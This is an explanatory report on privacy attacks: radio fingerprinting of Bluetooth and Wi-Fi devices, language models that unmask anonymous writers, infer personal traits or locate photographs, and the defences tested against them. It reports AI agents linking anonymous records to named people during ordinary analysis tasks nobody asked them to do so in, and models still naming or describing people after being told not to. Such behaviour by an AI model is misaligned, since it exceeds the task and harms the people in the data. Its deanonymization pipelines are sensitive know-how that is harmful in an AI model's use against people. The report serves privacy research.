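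Bluetooth devices can be recognisable even when everything in their messages changes. Phones, watches and earphones constantly broadcast short messages so that other devices can find them. Many regularly change their broadcast address to stop strangers from following them. But the radio inside stays the same, and no radio transmits at exactly the intended frequency. *AirCatch* (Mishra, Noubir and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which the errors ranged from 80 kilohertz too low to 40 kilohertz too high. These errors are at most about 33 parts per million of Bluetooth's frequency, but an inexpensive receiver can measure them.

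Givehchian, Bhaskar and colleagues measured such imperfections in 647 devices for *Evaluating Physical-Layer BLE Location Tracking Attacks on Mobile Devices* (2022) and found that about half had a unique fingerprint. That share would be smaller in a larger group. If the fingerprints were evenly spread, about 930 distinguishable ones, or ten bits, would be enough to make half of 647 devices unique. In a city with a million devices, each fingerprint would then fit about a thousand of them.

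The method works better on a device that the observer has already measured. Tom's Guide's *Your iPhone can be tracked via Bluetooth* reports 96% accuracy in following such a device with about $200 of equipment. Heat interferes with the method because the frequency error depends strongly on the temperature of the radio's oscillator. According to *An experimental study* (2024), phones are especially prone to this because their parts are packed tightly and cool poorly. Givehchian and colleagues themselves call the method "viable, although sometimes unreliable".

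UC San Diego's *Bluetooth Signals Can Be Used to Identify and Track Smartphones* stresses that the researchers could not learn anything about the phones' owners from the signals. To name an owner, an observer would have to measure the phone's signal while a known person was carrying it.

Mishra and colleagues used the same hardware flaw to protect people from stalkers. Tags such as Apple's AirTag help their owners find lost keys, but stalkers also hide them in victims' bags and cars. Phones can warn someone that an unknown tag is travelling with them, mostly by detecting the same identifier repeatedly. In the team's trials, the warnings took at least 30 minutes and sometimes more than an hour. A stalker can delay or prevent these warnings by modifying a tag to change its identifier very often.

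AirCatch ignores the identifiers and looks for a radio that stays close. For each message, it calculates the overall frequency error and a separate error for each possible step between neighbouring bits (0 to 0, 0 to 1, 1 to 0 and 1 to 1), because two radios with the same overall error may still differ when they switch from 0 to 1. It then groups messages with similar measurements. In a crowd, many identifiers come from many radios, so the measurements scatter. A modified tag in a victim's bag sends out many identifiers with almost identical measurements, so it stands out more if it changes its identifier more often. AirCatch raises an alarm if such a tight cluster of measurements persists for 40 minutes.

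The team tested AirCatch with a receiver costing about $10 on three commutes and at an airport, collecting about 55,000 messages in seven and a half hours. AirCatch detected every tracker they planted or simulated, including those that transmitted only once a minute, and raised no false alarms. But they chose the alarm threshold that worked best on these same recordings. A slightly lower one set off a false alarm at the airport, and a higher one missed trackers in a car. The system may make more mistakes in places where nobody has tuned it.

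In another test, a machine-learning classifier trained and tested on data from a single hour told tags of the same type apart by their frequency errors with about 85.5% accuracy. That may be enough to notice a radio that always stays near someone. Following one phone around a city for weeks is much harder, because the observer has to distinguish it from thousands of others in all kinds of weather.

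### People who carry no device

Someone who can recognise a person's walk from Wi-Fi signals can identify that person even if they have left their phone at home. Modern routers use several antennas to steer their signal towards a particular laptop, which is called beamforming. To check how its signal is arriving, the router sends out a test signal. The laptop measures how each frequency came through, compresses the result into a set of angles and sends them back. This reply is unencrypted, so any ordinary Wi-Fi card within range can record it.

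A person who walks through a room absorbs some of the Wi-Fi signal and reflects some of it, so a laptop's beamforming reports on that signal change from step to step. The laptop can belong to anyone. Earlier attempts to recognise people by Wi-Fi mostly used raw signal measurements, which fewer than 6% of devices in use can extract. By 2023, over half of devices supported beamforming reports.

Todt and colleagues recorded 197 people, recruited from a student panel in Karlsruhe, as they walked through a room. Because of technical problems, only 161 of them had usable beamforming data, with about 40 normal walks each. Each walk produced about 40 reports of 740 numbers each. The researchers trained a neural network on 80% of the walks, labelled with the walkers' identities, and tested it on the rest. It identified the right person 99.5% of the time, compared with 0.6% for random guessing. The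 attack depends on machine learning because the researchers can't explain exactly how a person's gait affects the reports, so they could not have written rules for recognising it.

The 99.5% figure applies to a closed set, meaning that every walk in the test came from one of the 161 people in the training data. The network had to choose one of them, so it would have matched any stranger to a participant. Todt and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test how it performs on people outside the training data.

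In a public place, nearly everyone is a stranger. Suppose an improved version could reject strangers and failed with only 1% of them. If one wanted person and 1,000 strangers walked past, it would raise about ten false alarms along with the correct one, so only about 9% of its alarms would be correct. Crowds add another difficulty because several people would disturb the signal at once, whereas each recording in the study captured one person walking.

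The conditions were also favourable. Participants could not wear baggy clothes, skirts, dresses or heels, which might have hidden their gait. The researchers note that this may have made people easier to recognise, though similar clothing may also have made them harder to tell apart. Each participant attended for at most an hour, so the training and test walks came from the same visit. The network might therefore have learned features of the visit, such as the state of the equipment, instead of the person's gait. To check this, the researchers gave it recordings of the empty room from just before each participant arrived. It could hardly ever link these to the right participants, which makes faulty equipment readings an unlikely explanation. But this test can't rule out that the network relied on participants' shoes, or show whether it would recognise the same person a month later in a different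 pair.

The network still recognised people reliably when they carried a backpack or a crate of bottles, although it had trained only on normal walks. It also worked for a laptop position in the next room, as long as the training walks came from that position too. But when the researchers trained the network with the device that sent the reports in one position and tested it with the device in another, accuracy was usually below 5%. It reached about 25% for two antennas at the same spot but different heights. An attacker would probably have to collect new labelled walks in every room, and perhaps again whenever people in a café changed seats.

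A regular visitor to one building is therefore at much greater risk than a passer-by in a city. Todt and colleagues describe a protester who normally carries a phone past a café but leaves it at home on the day of a demonstration. An observer could use the phone's signal on ordinary days to label the protester's walk, and then recognise that walk when the phone is absent. This would link the demonstrator to the regular passer-by, but the observer would still need to get a name from the phone company, a camera or a police officer waiting on the pavement.

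### Fixes at the source

Rouf and colleagues warned in 2010 that regularly changing a tyre sensor's identification number would not be enough to prevent tracking, because someone could still recognise a car by its combination of tyre pressures and temperatures. They proposed encrypting the whole message and adding a counter, so that identical readings would look different when transmitted. The sensors would need some memory and processing power, and garages would have to install matching keys in the car. In 2026, Lizarribar and colleagues knew of no car in production with such protection. *Can Tire Pressure Sensors Enable Vehicle Tracking?* (2026), a summary of their study from the Cyber-Defence Campus, whose Swiss defence researchers worked on it, again recommends encryption or identifiers that protect privacy. According to IMDEA Networks, current cybersecurity regulations for vehicles don't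 specifically cover the sensors.

Changing one identifier does little to prevent tracking if another stays fixed. Tile's tracking tags rotate an identifier inside their messages, but *Security and Privacy Analysis of Tile's Location Tracking Protocol* (2025) found that the Tile Mate tag also keeps broadcasting a fixed address that identifies it. Some newer cars broadcast safety messages to one another under temporary pseudonyms. *A Survey of Security and Privacy Issues in V2X Communication Systems* (2022) cites research that could link the pseudonyms and track up to 80% of vehicles using details such as their size. Browser makers face the same problem with dozens of settings. One solution is for browsers to give every website the same standard answers, which hides each user in a group, much as k-anonymity does, but may make some sites display badly.

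Encrypting the Wi-Fi reports would stop outsiders from reading them, but it would require changing the Wi-Fi standard and could leave older devices incompatible. It would also not stop an observer who has the network's password, such as the café's owner. Sending fewer reports barely reduced the accuracy of Todt and colleagues' attack, and adding noise to the reports could make the router aim its signal badly and slow the connection. The researchers found no easy solution and suggested that the standard for Wi-Fi sensing might have to abandon beamforming.

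Engineers have explored ways to disguise a Bluetooth radio's frequency error on certain chips, which would make phones harder to follow. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that a tracker with the same disguise could escape detection by AirCatch, so the technique could protect stalkers as well as phone owners.

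## Language models that find the person behind anonymous text

Narayanan and Shmatikov's attack on the Netflix data relied on two sets of records that both listed films, ratings and dates. Most of what people write online is ordinary prose without such fields. A complaint about the ferry may hint at the writer's home town, and a joke about the boss may hint at their occupation. Until recently, someone had to read the text to find these details. An investigator might do so for one suspect but not for 100,000 accounts, so attacks like the one on Netflix hardly affected people who posted under made-up names.

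### From prose to a match

Lermen and colleagues modelled their method on the Netflix attack and used language models to carry out its steps. They call the four stages extract, search, reason and calibrate. For example, an attacker might want to know which of many named profiles on another site belongs to the woman who comments on a film forum in lower case and mentions that her town's only cinema has closed.

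In the extract stage, a language model reads what she has posted and summarises whatever might set her apart, such as places, work, interests, writing habits and details she mentions in passing. It does the same for every profile that might be hers. The search stage converts each summary into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A computer can quickly compare huge numbers of these lists, which narrows the pool to perhaps 100 people.

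Embeddings are good at finding people who resemble her, but they often don't rank the right person first. In the reason stage, a language model reads the shortlisted summaries and picks the likeliest one, or none, and a more expensive model checks that match closely. This check might reveal that the candidate also complained about losing a cinema, but in a different country. Calibration then separates the more reliable matches from the doubtful ones. The model can rate its confidence in each match, or it can compare matches two at a time, as in a chess tournament, until they are ranked from most to least plausible. The attacker keeps only the best-ranked matches.

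The researchers tried this on 987 LinkedIn profiles, which list people's careers under their real names. They looked for each person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. For comparison, they adapted the Netflix method, using a language model to fill in a table of 332 attributes such as cities, employers and programming languages. At 99% precision, the Netflix method found 0.1% of the accounts and embeddings alone found 4.4%. Adding the reason stage to embeddings raised this to 45.1%. Most of the gain came from having a model read the candidates' summaries, which no earlier software could do.

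Recall fell slowly as the number of candidates grew. At 90% precision, it dropped from 68% with 1,000 candidates to 55% with 89,000. If the trend continued, recall would be about 45% with a million candidates, though nobody has tested that.

The method did much worse when there was less text to work with. Lermen and colleagues took 9,781 people who had posted in Reddit's main film community and in at least one of five smaller ones, and treated each person's posts in the two places as separate accounts. They reduced the posts to a list of films, estimated ratings and dates. When 99% of its matches were correct, the method linked the accounts of only 2.8% of these people, while the Netflix method linked none. Almost half of them had mentioned just one film in both places, and one film is rarely enough to pick someone out of nearly 10,000. Among people who had mentioned at least ten of the same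 films in both places, the share linked rose to 17%.

Most people reveal more than their taste in films, so in a third test the team kept everything informative in Reddit users' comments. They split each user's history into an earlier and a later half, with a year's gap between them. The full method matched the two halves for about a third of 5,000 users, from a pool of 10,000, at 99% precision.

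### The people in the tests

In a separate experiment, Lermen and colleagues' web-searching agent correctly named 226 of 338 Hacker News users, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile. It named the wrong person 25 times and made no guess for the rest, which gives 67% recall at 90% precision. It did worse on two smaller groups from Reddit, naming 13 of 25 academics and nine of 36 people who had asked for career advice in software engineering. Many in the second group had discussed their field only in general terms, without mentioning a project or an employer.

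All 338 people had openly linked to their LinkedIn profiles before the researchers removed the links, so they had little reason to be careful about what else they revealed. Recall would surely be lower among people who are trying to hide, but nobody knows how much lower, because researchers can't check a guess about someone whose identity they don't know.

Lermen and colleagues argue that the rate of wrong guesses should stay the same for other people even if recall falls, since a well-calibrated attacker has no reason to make more mistakes about the average user. Precision would still fall, because it also depends on the number of right guesses. If the agent had made the same 25 mistakes but named only 34 of the 338 users correctly, its precision would have been 58%. A stricter threshold limits this drop. In the LinkedIn test at 99% precision, the method gave a wrong answer for only about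 one target in 220, so even if its recall had been 5% instead of 45%, about 92% of its answers would have been right. But every target in that test had an account in the pool. An attacker who searches for people who aren't in it will get more false matches.

### Interviews with the names removed

In December 2025, Anthropic published transcripts of 1,250 interviews in which an AI interviewer asked professionals how they use AI at work. The company had redacted some identifying details, but the day after publication a researcher wrote to say that the redaction didn't work.

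Li (2026) describes the attack in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*. Of the 125 scientists in the collection, 24 talked about work they had published. Li had an agent search the web for each publication and rate how well the candidates matched. Seven interviews received the top rating, and Li accepted six after checking them by hand. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes. Finding a paper doesn't always identify the speaker, because most papers have several authors, but some of the six had talked about a thesis or dissertation, which has only one.

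The interview format made this easier. Scientists often mentioned a project in general terms at first, then described the method, the timing and the make-up of the team when the AI interviewer asked follow-up questions. Some also criticised colleagues or admitted doubts about their own technical skills, which they might not have done under their own names.

Anthropic replied that the participants had consented to the release of the raw transcripts, and that it had advised them to leave out identifying information if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Li points out that the script for one group of participants had promised that nothing they shared would be "personally attributed to you". The advice also works only if people can tell which details could identify them. A scientist knows that a name or a university could,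 but may not realize that a description of a laboratory method could too.

Other teams tried to identify people from the same interviews. Lermen and colleagues tried 33 of the scientists and believe they named nine correctly and two wrongly. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, confirmed six, but they can't tell whether these are Li's six because neither team has published names. None of the teams had the real names to check against. They judged each match by how well the interview fitted the person's public record, so they could have mistaken a convincing coincidence for a correct match.

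Wen and Li went through all 1,250 interviews. Their first pass produced a confident answer for 124, but in 60 of those cases the agent had only found Anthropic's dataset online. They repeated the search up to four times for each remaining candidate and accepted a name only if it came up at least three times. This left 43 matches, or 3.4% of the interviews. Scientists were easier to find than other workers, and only three of the 43 came from the 125 interviews with people in creative professions.

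To measure accuracy, Wen and Li then made interviews based on people whose identities they knew. They picked 822 people who had invited questions from the public on Reddit and linked to web pages about themselves. A language model turned facts from those pages into invented interviews in the style of Anthropic's, leaving out names and other direct identifiers. Human judges could tell the real and invented interviews apart only 49% of the time, no better than chance. Wen and Li tested 15 combinations of models and settings, such as web search, and blocked results from the Reddit forum where they had found the 822 people. The five best combinations each identified between 47.0% and 48.3% of them.

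Three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, identified 15% to 28% of the people without web search, using only what they had learned in training. Agents that could search had the most difficulty finding the right page. The best of them retrieved a page with the person's name for 53% of the interviews. Once an agent had such a page, it identified the person correctly in 91% of cases.

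The models' confidence ratings were also a fairly good guide to which suggestions were correct. The six strongest configurations with web search had a precision of only 18% to 45% across all their suggestions, partly because a model could suggest several names for one interview. When Wen and Li kept only the suggestions that the models rated as high-confidence, precision rose to between 89% and 97%. An attacker can apply the same filter without extra effort.

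The gap between 48% and 3.4% mostly reflects who the people were. Everyone in the synthetic set had a public web page, and more than half were journalists, filmmakers, company founders, professors or actors. Their interviews were built from facts already online. Many ordinary employees have no page that describes their work, so an agent has nothing to find. Even in the synthetic set, the average configuration confidently identified 51% of the professors but only 6% of the actors. Universities and journals list a professor's field, employer and publications, which together fit one person, while an actor shares each film credit with a large cast.

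The number of identifiable people among the 1,250 could be well above the 43 (3.4%) that Wen and Li reported, because they ran most of the search with a small model and discarded every answer that didn't recur. Some of the 43 identifications could also be wrong.

### Identification that nobody asked for

In these experiments, someone told the model to find a person. Ko and colleagues tested whether agents also identify people while doing ordinary work. They created pairs of tables with ten records each. In each pair, one table was anonymous, the other included identities, and exactly one person appeared in both. In one case, the user asked whether customers who write product reviews spend more over time. The researchers then checked whether the agent had worked out which anonymous reviewer was which customer.

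When the user did not openly ask for anyone who appeared in both tables, Claude 4.5 still made the link in 70% to 80% of cases, depending on the kind of data. OpenAI's o4-mini made it in 25% to 50% of cases. GPT-5 made it in at most 25%, and never with one kind of data. When the user did openly ask, GPT-5's rate rose to between 80% and 90%, so it had been able to make the link.

This test was easy because the tables had matching columns and only ten rows, and the researchers had chosen questions that neither table could answer alone. An analyst who wants to know whether reviewers spend more has to connect reviews to customers, so the agents had an ordinary reason to link the two. But a company that forbids its staff to re-identify customers could still end up re-identifying them by asking an agent an innocent question about sales.

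Ko and colleagues also gave agents messier material. In 2006, the internet company AOL published its users' search histories with their names removed. The team chose 40 histories with repeated searches about the same places, jobs or unusual interests, and an agent found ten people whose public records fitted. From 30 ChatGPT conversations, it named only a single person, who was one of at most 12 possible authors. Most of the other conversations narrowed the author down only to a broad category, such as people in one line of work.

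### Recognising a writer

These attacks rely mainly on the content of people's writing. Researchers in stylometry, the measurement of writing style, have long tried to identify authors by their style, for instance by counting common words such as "of" and "but". They correct for similarities that come from a shared topic. Language models don't separate style from content, and in April 2026 several writers discovered that a model could recognise them from a few paragraphs.

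The journalist Kelsey Piper described the first widely discussed test in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*. She pasted 125 words from an unpublished column about a television series into Claude Opus 4.7 and asked who had written them. Claude named her. ChatGPT guessed the columnist Matthew Yglesias, and Gemini guessed the blogger Scott Alexander. Piper had turned off the features that might have revealed her identity to Claude, and a friend got the same answer on his own computer.

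Piper concedes that this was an easy case, because she has published a lot and few people write political columns. But Claude also identified her from a school progress report, a film review, about 500 words of a fantasy novel and a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier.

Others soon reported similar results. According to FlowingData's *Writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026), the Washington Post columnist Megan McArdle found that Claude needed 1,132 words of her unpublished science fiction novel to identify her, and fewer of the eulogy she gave for her mother. Stevens (2026), in *Claude knows who you are*, claims to be one of the most minor personalities on the internet. Claude said it had never heard of Stevens, but reliably gave the name when given the writing. In Järviniemi's *A case study on truesight capabilities of Claude Opus 4.7*, a few short messages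 translated from Finnish were enough for Claude to name the author about half the time. One message mentioned a list of Finns, a clue beyond writing style, but another message was sometimes enough on its own.

Piper also tried passages by friends who publish little under their own names, and Claude couldn't identify the writers. For one friend's messages from a private chat group, it named Piper and another member of the group. It attributed another friend's writing to a third friend. Piper thinks that people pick up habits of style from their social circle, so a model can identify the circle but name the wrong member. Such a mistake is dangerous because it looks plausible. An employer who pastes in an anonymous complaint may get the name of someone else in the same office.

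Readers can't use a model's explanation to check its answer. When Claude identified Piper as the author of a film review, its explanation was partly that effective altruists, members of a charitable movement, famously love that film. Piper doubts that they do, and thinks the model picks up patterns it can't describe and produces a made-up reason afterwards.

The ability also varied from one version to the next. In a follow-up post, *Claude doesn't know who you are*, Stevens reported that Claude Opus 4.8 refused the task more often and never gave the right name when it did guess. Other people got mixed results. Opus 4.7 had recognised one writer from an article. The writer found that Opus 4.8 didn't name them in its first twenty guesses for the same text, but did recognise them from 500 words of another. Some readers thought Anthropic had trained the model to hide the skill, while others thought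 the model was just worse.

Such tests are a poor guide to how often models can identify an author, because the people who try them tend to be prolific writers and successes are more likely to be shared than failures. In December 2026, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues published the first large controlled study, *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*. They gave models a single text and asked who wrote it. The models had no web search, list of candidates or samples of anyone's writing.

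The main test used 15,136 anonymous peer reviews written by 3,342 researchers for ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. The reviews had never been published with the reviewers' names, so no model could have memorised the answers. One member of the team had helped to run the conference, and only he handled the reviews. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer 55% of the time, Claude Opus 5.5 49%, and the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 5%. On a sample of 2,000 reviews, giving Fable 5.2 the conference's public list of reviewers raised its accuracy from 55% to 76%.

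On new Reddit comments, Fable 5.2 gave the right username 31% of the time. Accuracy was 69% for users with more than 500 posts in the same community over the past year and 2% for those with none. It also varied by subject, from 79% in a forum on the programming language C++ to 13% in one on anthropology.

Desai and colleagues found a simple way to predict who is at risk. They gave the model only a person's name and asked it to rate its familiarity with that person from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 correctly named the reviewer for 76% of the reviews by people it rated 3, and for none of those by people it rated 0. This fits Piper's experience with her friends. A model that works from memory can name only people whose writing it was trained on, so someone who has never published under a name or a lasting pseudonym is fairly safe from this attack.

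It is less clear how much of this comes from writing style. Opus 5.5 received five keywords about the topic of each of 34 new research papers and had to suggest two people who work on it. One of them was an author of the paper in 12% of cases. With the title and abstract, the figure was 53%. When the model saw the full text and had to name an author, it was right 76% of the time. Knowing who works on what therefore explains much of the success with papers. The full text adds style, but also references, methods and arguments. Fable 5.2's explanations for its correct answers about the ICML reviews also tended to mention technical reasoning or earlier research, while those for its wrong answers focused on the layout.

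This may be why the results are so much better than Rocher and colleagues' forecast for recognising authors, which was based on a program that analysed style. The language models had probably also been trained on the reviewers' papers, including those published after 2020, and could connect a reviewer's objections with their own research. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) describes an agent that combines the two approaches. It searches the web for possible authors, then gives a language model measurements of their style to compare.

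### Ability or cost

The evidence for Lermen and colleagues' view that language models mainly reduce the effort of identifying people is weaker than it looks. Language models beat older software, 45.1% to 0.1%, but nobody gave the same accounts to human investigators. The researchers only estimated that a person might need hours.

Ko and colleagues' rerun of the Netflix attack offers a better comparison, though only with specialists' software. They gave agents a pool of 1,000 subscribers and a few of a target's ratings, with errors added. With eight ratings, the agents and the original method all found 97% to 99% of their targets. With only two, GPT-5 found 79%, the original method 56% to 60%, and Claude 4.5 53%. Overall, the agents were about as good as a program that experts had designed for this one task, and their users only had to describe the task in plain English.

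Recognising writers is the clearest example of a new ability. An experienced editor might guess who wrote a review in their own small field. No editor has read enough to do this for thousands of reviewers and for strangers on Reddit as well, and working faster or for less money would not change that.

For agents that search the web, cost is still the better explanation. An attacker cares about the cost of each success, which depends on how many attempts fail. Lermen and colleagues paid between $1.50 and $6 for each Hacker News user they named correctly, and Li paid at most $2 per match. At the 3.4% success rate from the full set of Anthropic interviews, attempts costing $4 each would cost about $116 per success, not counting repeated runs and manual checking. That is the cost of little more than two hours of an investigator's time at $50 an hour. A stalker or an employer with one target might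 gladly spend that much, but someone who wants to unmask everybody on a large website would have to consider the total cost and the people wrongly named.

### Disguises and instructions

Wen and Li tested several defences on 143 of their synthetic interviews. They chose only interviews that at least one configuration had solved, so accuracy before any defence is applied is much higher than in the full set.

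| Defence | Average accuracy of 12 configurations |
|---|---|
| None | 75.1% |
| Mask names of people, places and organisations | 62.0% |
| Mask names, then paraphrase | 45.9% |
| Delete passages that a trained model marks as identifying | 35.1% |
| Replace true details with false ones | 34.2% |
| Leave the text alone but instruct the model not to identify anyone | 21.6% |

Companies and researchers commonly mask names when they release text, but this did little to prevent identification. At least one attack configuration still identified the speaker in 85.3% of the masked interviews. Masking software looks for certain types of words, but a job, a project and a period of years can identify someone without a name. Deleting the passages that attackers had used worked much better, though it removed about six times as much text.

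False details confused many of the models, but some treated the contradictions as transcript errors and still identified the right person. This defence also spoils the interviews for anyone who wants to learn from them. A historian of science, for example, can't use a transcript in which the scientist's field is made up.

The instruction not to identify anyone had the largest average effect, but the effect varied greatly between models. Two configurations stopped naming people correctly, while Gemini 3.7 Flash still identified half of them and Llama 4 Maverick identified slightly more than it had without the instruction. In 37% of the cases where a model withheld a name, the right name had already appeared in its search results. In 58% of the cases where a name was withheld, the model still described the person. One such answer gave the person's field, job and two employers, which anyone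 could type into a search engine.

An instruction like this can't stop an attacker who writes the instructions, but it makes more sense against accidental identification. In Ko and colleagues' harmless tasks, a similar instruction cut Claude 4.5's rate of linking people from 77% to 7%, while its task completion score fell only from 0.97 to 0.92.

Writers can also try to disguise their style. Desai and colleagues had a model rewrite texts to make the author harder to recognise while keeping the meaning. Opus 5.5's accuracy at identifying authors fell from 17% to 10% on Reddit comments and from about 41% to 15% on a separate set of private peer reviews. Rewriting protected well-known authors much less. Of 34 stories by writers whom Opus 5.5 rated as very familiar, it recognised 32 before the rewriting and an average of 27.5 afterwards. A rewritten text keeps its plot and subject, and these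 can still reveal the author, for example when only a few people write about that subject.

Imitating someone else's writing is another possible disguise. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) tested six models on short product reviews and found that most were poor at imitation. Newer models may be better, at least with people they know. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 only a Reddit username and a community, and asked it to write two comments in that user's style. Among users whom it both knew well and could recognise from their real comments, Opus 5.5 itself attributed at least one of the fakes to the target 45% of the time. Someone could use the same skill to frame a person by making an anonymous threat look like that person's work.

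Lermen and colleagues suggest that websites can make these attacks harder by limiting automated access and bulk downloads. They are pessimistic about AI companies' ability to block the attacks, because requests to summarise, search or rank look harmless individually. Deleting old posts may keep them out of future searches, but Desai and colleagues point out that it doesn't remove what existing models have learned from them. The developer of an open-weight model can't withdraw the copies that people have downloaded.

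## Inferring facts that nobody disclosed

A language model that can't identify who wrote a comment may still infer the writer's age, home town or health. This is called attribute inference, and it doesn't require a name, as in the example of the shop and the loyalty card. It can also harm people whose names are already known. An employer knows her employees' names, but she learns something new if software infers from an employee's emails that the employee is pregnant.

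*InferPriv* (2026) tests AI assistants that write replies for their users, and it separates disclosed facts from inferred ones. A second model sees only the reply and has to guess facts about the sender. If the reply asks for a low-sodium meal, the second model has to name the reason, which might be high blood pressure. Repeating the request doesn't count as a guess.

### From a comment to a profile

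Suppose someone posts this on a sleep forum: "Dozed off on the subway after nights and went the whole way round. Twenty years since my Highers and I still check my sums twice on the drug round."

Highers are Scottish school exams, which pupils usually take between 16 and 18. Scotland's only subway is in Glasgow, and it runs in a loop, so a sleeping passenger ends up back at the start. On a drug round, a nurse gives patients on a hospital ward their medicines. The writer is therefore probably a nurse in Glasgow, aged about 36 to 38.

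No single clue would be enough. "Subway" alone would more likely suggest New York, and estimating the writer's age requires combining the exams with the twenty years. The guess could be wrong, since the writer may have taken Highers in middle age. But a Glaswegian would probably make the same guess at once, and a language model contains this sort of local knowledge about thousands of places.

Older software had to learn such connections from data about people whose traits were already known. *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) used the Facebook Likes of more than 58,000 volunteers, who also supplied personal details and took psychological tests. The researchers condensed the Likes into a smaller number of patterns and used regression, a standard statistical method, to predict traits from them. Their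 model distinguished gay men from straight men with 88% accuracy, Democrats from Republicans with 85%, and African Americans from white Americans with 95%.

A language model can infer undisclosed facts without any volunteers. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, gave nine models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked them to infer eight personal attributes, such as location, income and relationship status. The best model, GPT-4, was right on its first guess 85.5% of the time, with accuracy ranging from 97.8% for sex to 62.5% for income. In one of the paper's examples, a commuter complains about waiting for a "hook turn", a traffic manoeuvre associated with Melbourne.

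Two of the researchers had spent a week, or 112 working hours, going through the same profiles by hand. At $20 an hour, that would have cost about $2,250. GPT-4, running eight queries at once, took 27.5 minutes and cost about $20.

GPT-4 still inferred commenters' locations correctly about 55% of the time after a commercial tool had blanked out names, places, dates and numbers, compared with 86% before. The tool left local slang and habits of speech in place. It worked best on comments that stated a fact almost openly, and hardly at all on those the researchers had found hardest to interpret.

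A chatbot can also ask questions to draw out missing personal details. Staab and colleagues told one copy of GPT-4 to chat pleasantly while secretly trying to find out a user's home location, age and sex. Another copy played the user, with instructions not to reveal any of this. The first copy's guesses were right 59% of the time. Real people might be more or less guarded than a model playing a part, but the researchers considered it unethical to test this on them.

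Agents with web search can start from a name instead of a text. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, gave an agent the names and employers of 30 computer scientists who had agreed to take part. The agent searched the web and used each new fact to decide what to search for next. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it collected about 96 facts per person, of which 93% were correct. Human experts took 18 minutes per person and found 15 facts, all correct. The researchers estimated that the agent cost under $3 per person.

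Chen and colleagues call their sample a worst case, because scientists publish so much about themselves. The 96 facts also include many that a web page stated outright, so the 93% doesn't measure inference alone. In a separate survey, 60 people rated conclusions drawn from several sources as more invasive than those drawn from one. But they disagreed widely about whether looking into public information invades privacy at all. Many people seem to object to the combined profile without being sure that gathering the information was wrong.

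### Locating photographs

A photograph can reveal where someone lives or spends time even after its owner has deleted the GPS coordinates that phones attach to pictures. Shi, Xiao and colleagues tested this in *Not Where You Think* (2026) on 525 outdoor photographs from around the world, after removing any that showed a famous landmark or directly revealed the location. In their method, an AI model first lists the clues in the picture without guessing the place, then searches the web and narrows the location from country to region, city and street.

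In one example, the model identified a Sephora, a Blue Nile and a Pinstripes in a photo. All are chains with branches in many places, but the model found a shopping district in Austin, Texas, that had all three. It then named the apartment building from which someone had taken the photo.

Gemini 3 Flash placed 25.7% of the photographs within a kilometre and 58.5% within 25 kilometres, for about 17 cents each. Its median error was nine kilometres, but its average error was 521 kilometres because a few guesses were very far off. Plants, climate and terrain mostly helped it find the region, while signs and small pieces of street equipment helped it find the street.

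Results vary greatly with the kind of photograph. Grainge, Waheed and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models*, used pictures that resembled social media posts, and about 85% of these pictures contained text. Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Doxing via the Lens*, took 500 photographs in California, including staged selfies and pictures of private homes. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Where or Who?*, tested newer models on street-view images and pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr.

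| Photographs | Model | Correctly placed |
|---|---|---|
| Like social media posts, mostly with text (Grainge and colleagues) | GPT-4.1 | 61% within 1 km |
| Outdoor, without landmarks (Shi and colleagues) | Gemini 3 Flash | 25.7% within 1 km |
| Flickr (Jiang and colleagues) | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24.3% within 1 km |
| Selfies and homes in California (Luo and colleagues) | GPT-5, with three guesses | 22% within 564 m |
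| Street views (Jiang and colleagues) | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 7% within 1 km |

Even the 7% is probably too high as a measure of inference, because 274 of the 5,000 street views had readable GPS coordinates printed on them. Those images could account for most of the successes.

Luo and colleagues chose 564 metres because California law treats location data as sensitive if it places someone within 1,850 feet. With one guess, the reasoning models they tested placed an average of 11.6% of pictures within that distance. Excluding the Claude models, which often didn't give an address, the reasoning models did about twice as well as non-experts the team recruited online. Pictures of homes were harder to place than portraits taken in public. Reflections were harder still, and the models placed only 3.5% of them. The team included reflections because of a Japanese case in which a stalker used the reflection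 in a celebrity's eyes.

Jiang and colleagues found a different problem with programs built specially for this task, which compare a new picture with a large collection of pictures whose locations are known. On the Flickr test, 75% of the pictures came from photographers who also had work in the collection. The leading program placed 32.7% of the test pictures within a kilometre of where they were taken, but only 12.1% after the researchers removed those photographers' work from the collection. When they instead removed the same number of pictures mostly at random, the program placed 25.1%. It had partly been recognising the photographer and guessing that they were somewhere they had been before. That would still help a stalker who has a victim's earlier photographs, but it is weak evidence of how well the program can locate a stranger.

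Shi and colleagues developed a tool that makes pictures safer to share by replacing a few details that reveal where they were taken with ones that suggest another place. With these changes, Gemini 3 Flash placed 3.8% of pictures within a kilometre of their true location, down from 25.7%. In a test on GPT-5 mini, erasing the clues was much less effective than replacing them.

### The AOL search logs

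In August 2006, AOL published more than 20 million searches by about 650,000 people. It had replaced each name with a number, but kept each person's searches together under that number. Within days, reporters at the *New York Times* had traced one number to Thelma Arnold, a widow in Georgia. Her searches included hand tremors, the effects of nicotine and bipolar disorder. Anyone profiling her from the log might have concluded that she was a smoker in poor health, but Arnold explained that she looked up medical conditions for her friends.

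Reading these logs used to take a person many hours. In 2026, an experimenter gave them to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and asked it to profile five to ten users at a time. The experimenter looked at the searches only after the agent had finished. One user had made 3,349 searches in three months. Claude described the user as a married, middle-aged evangelical woman who lived near Houston, had recently had surgery, and was struggling with her feelings about an online romance.

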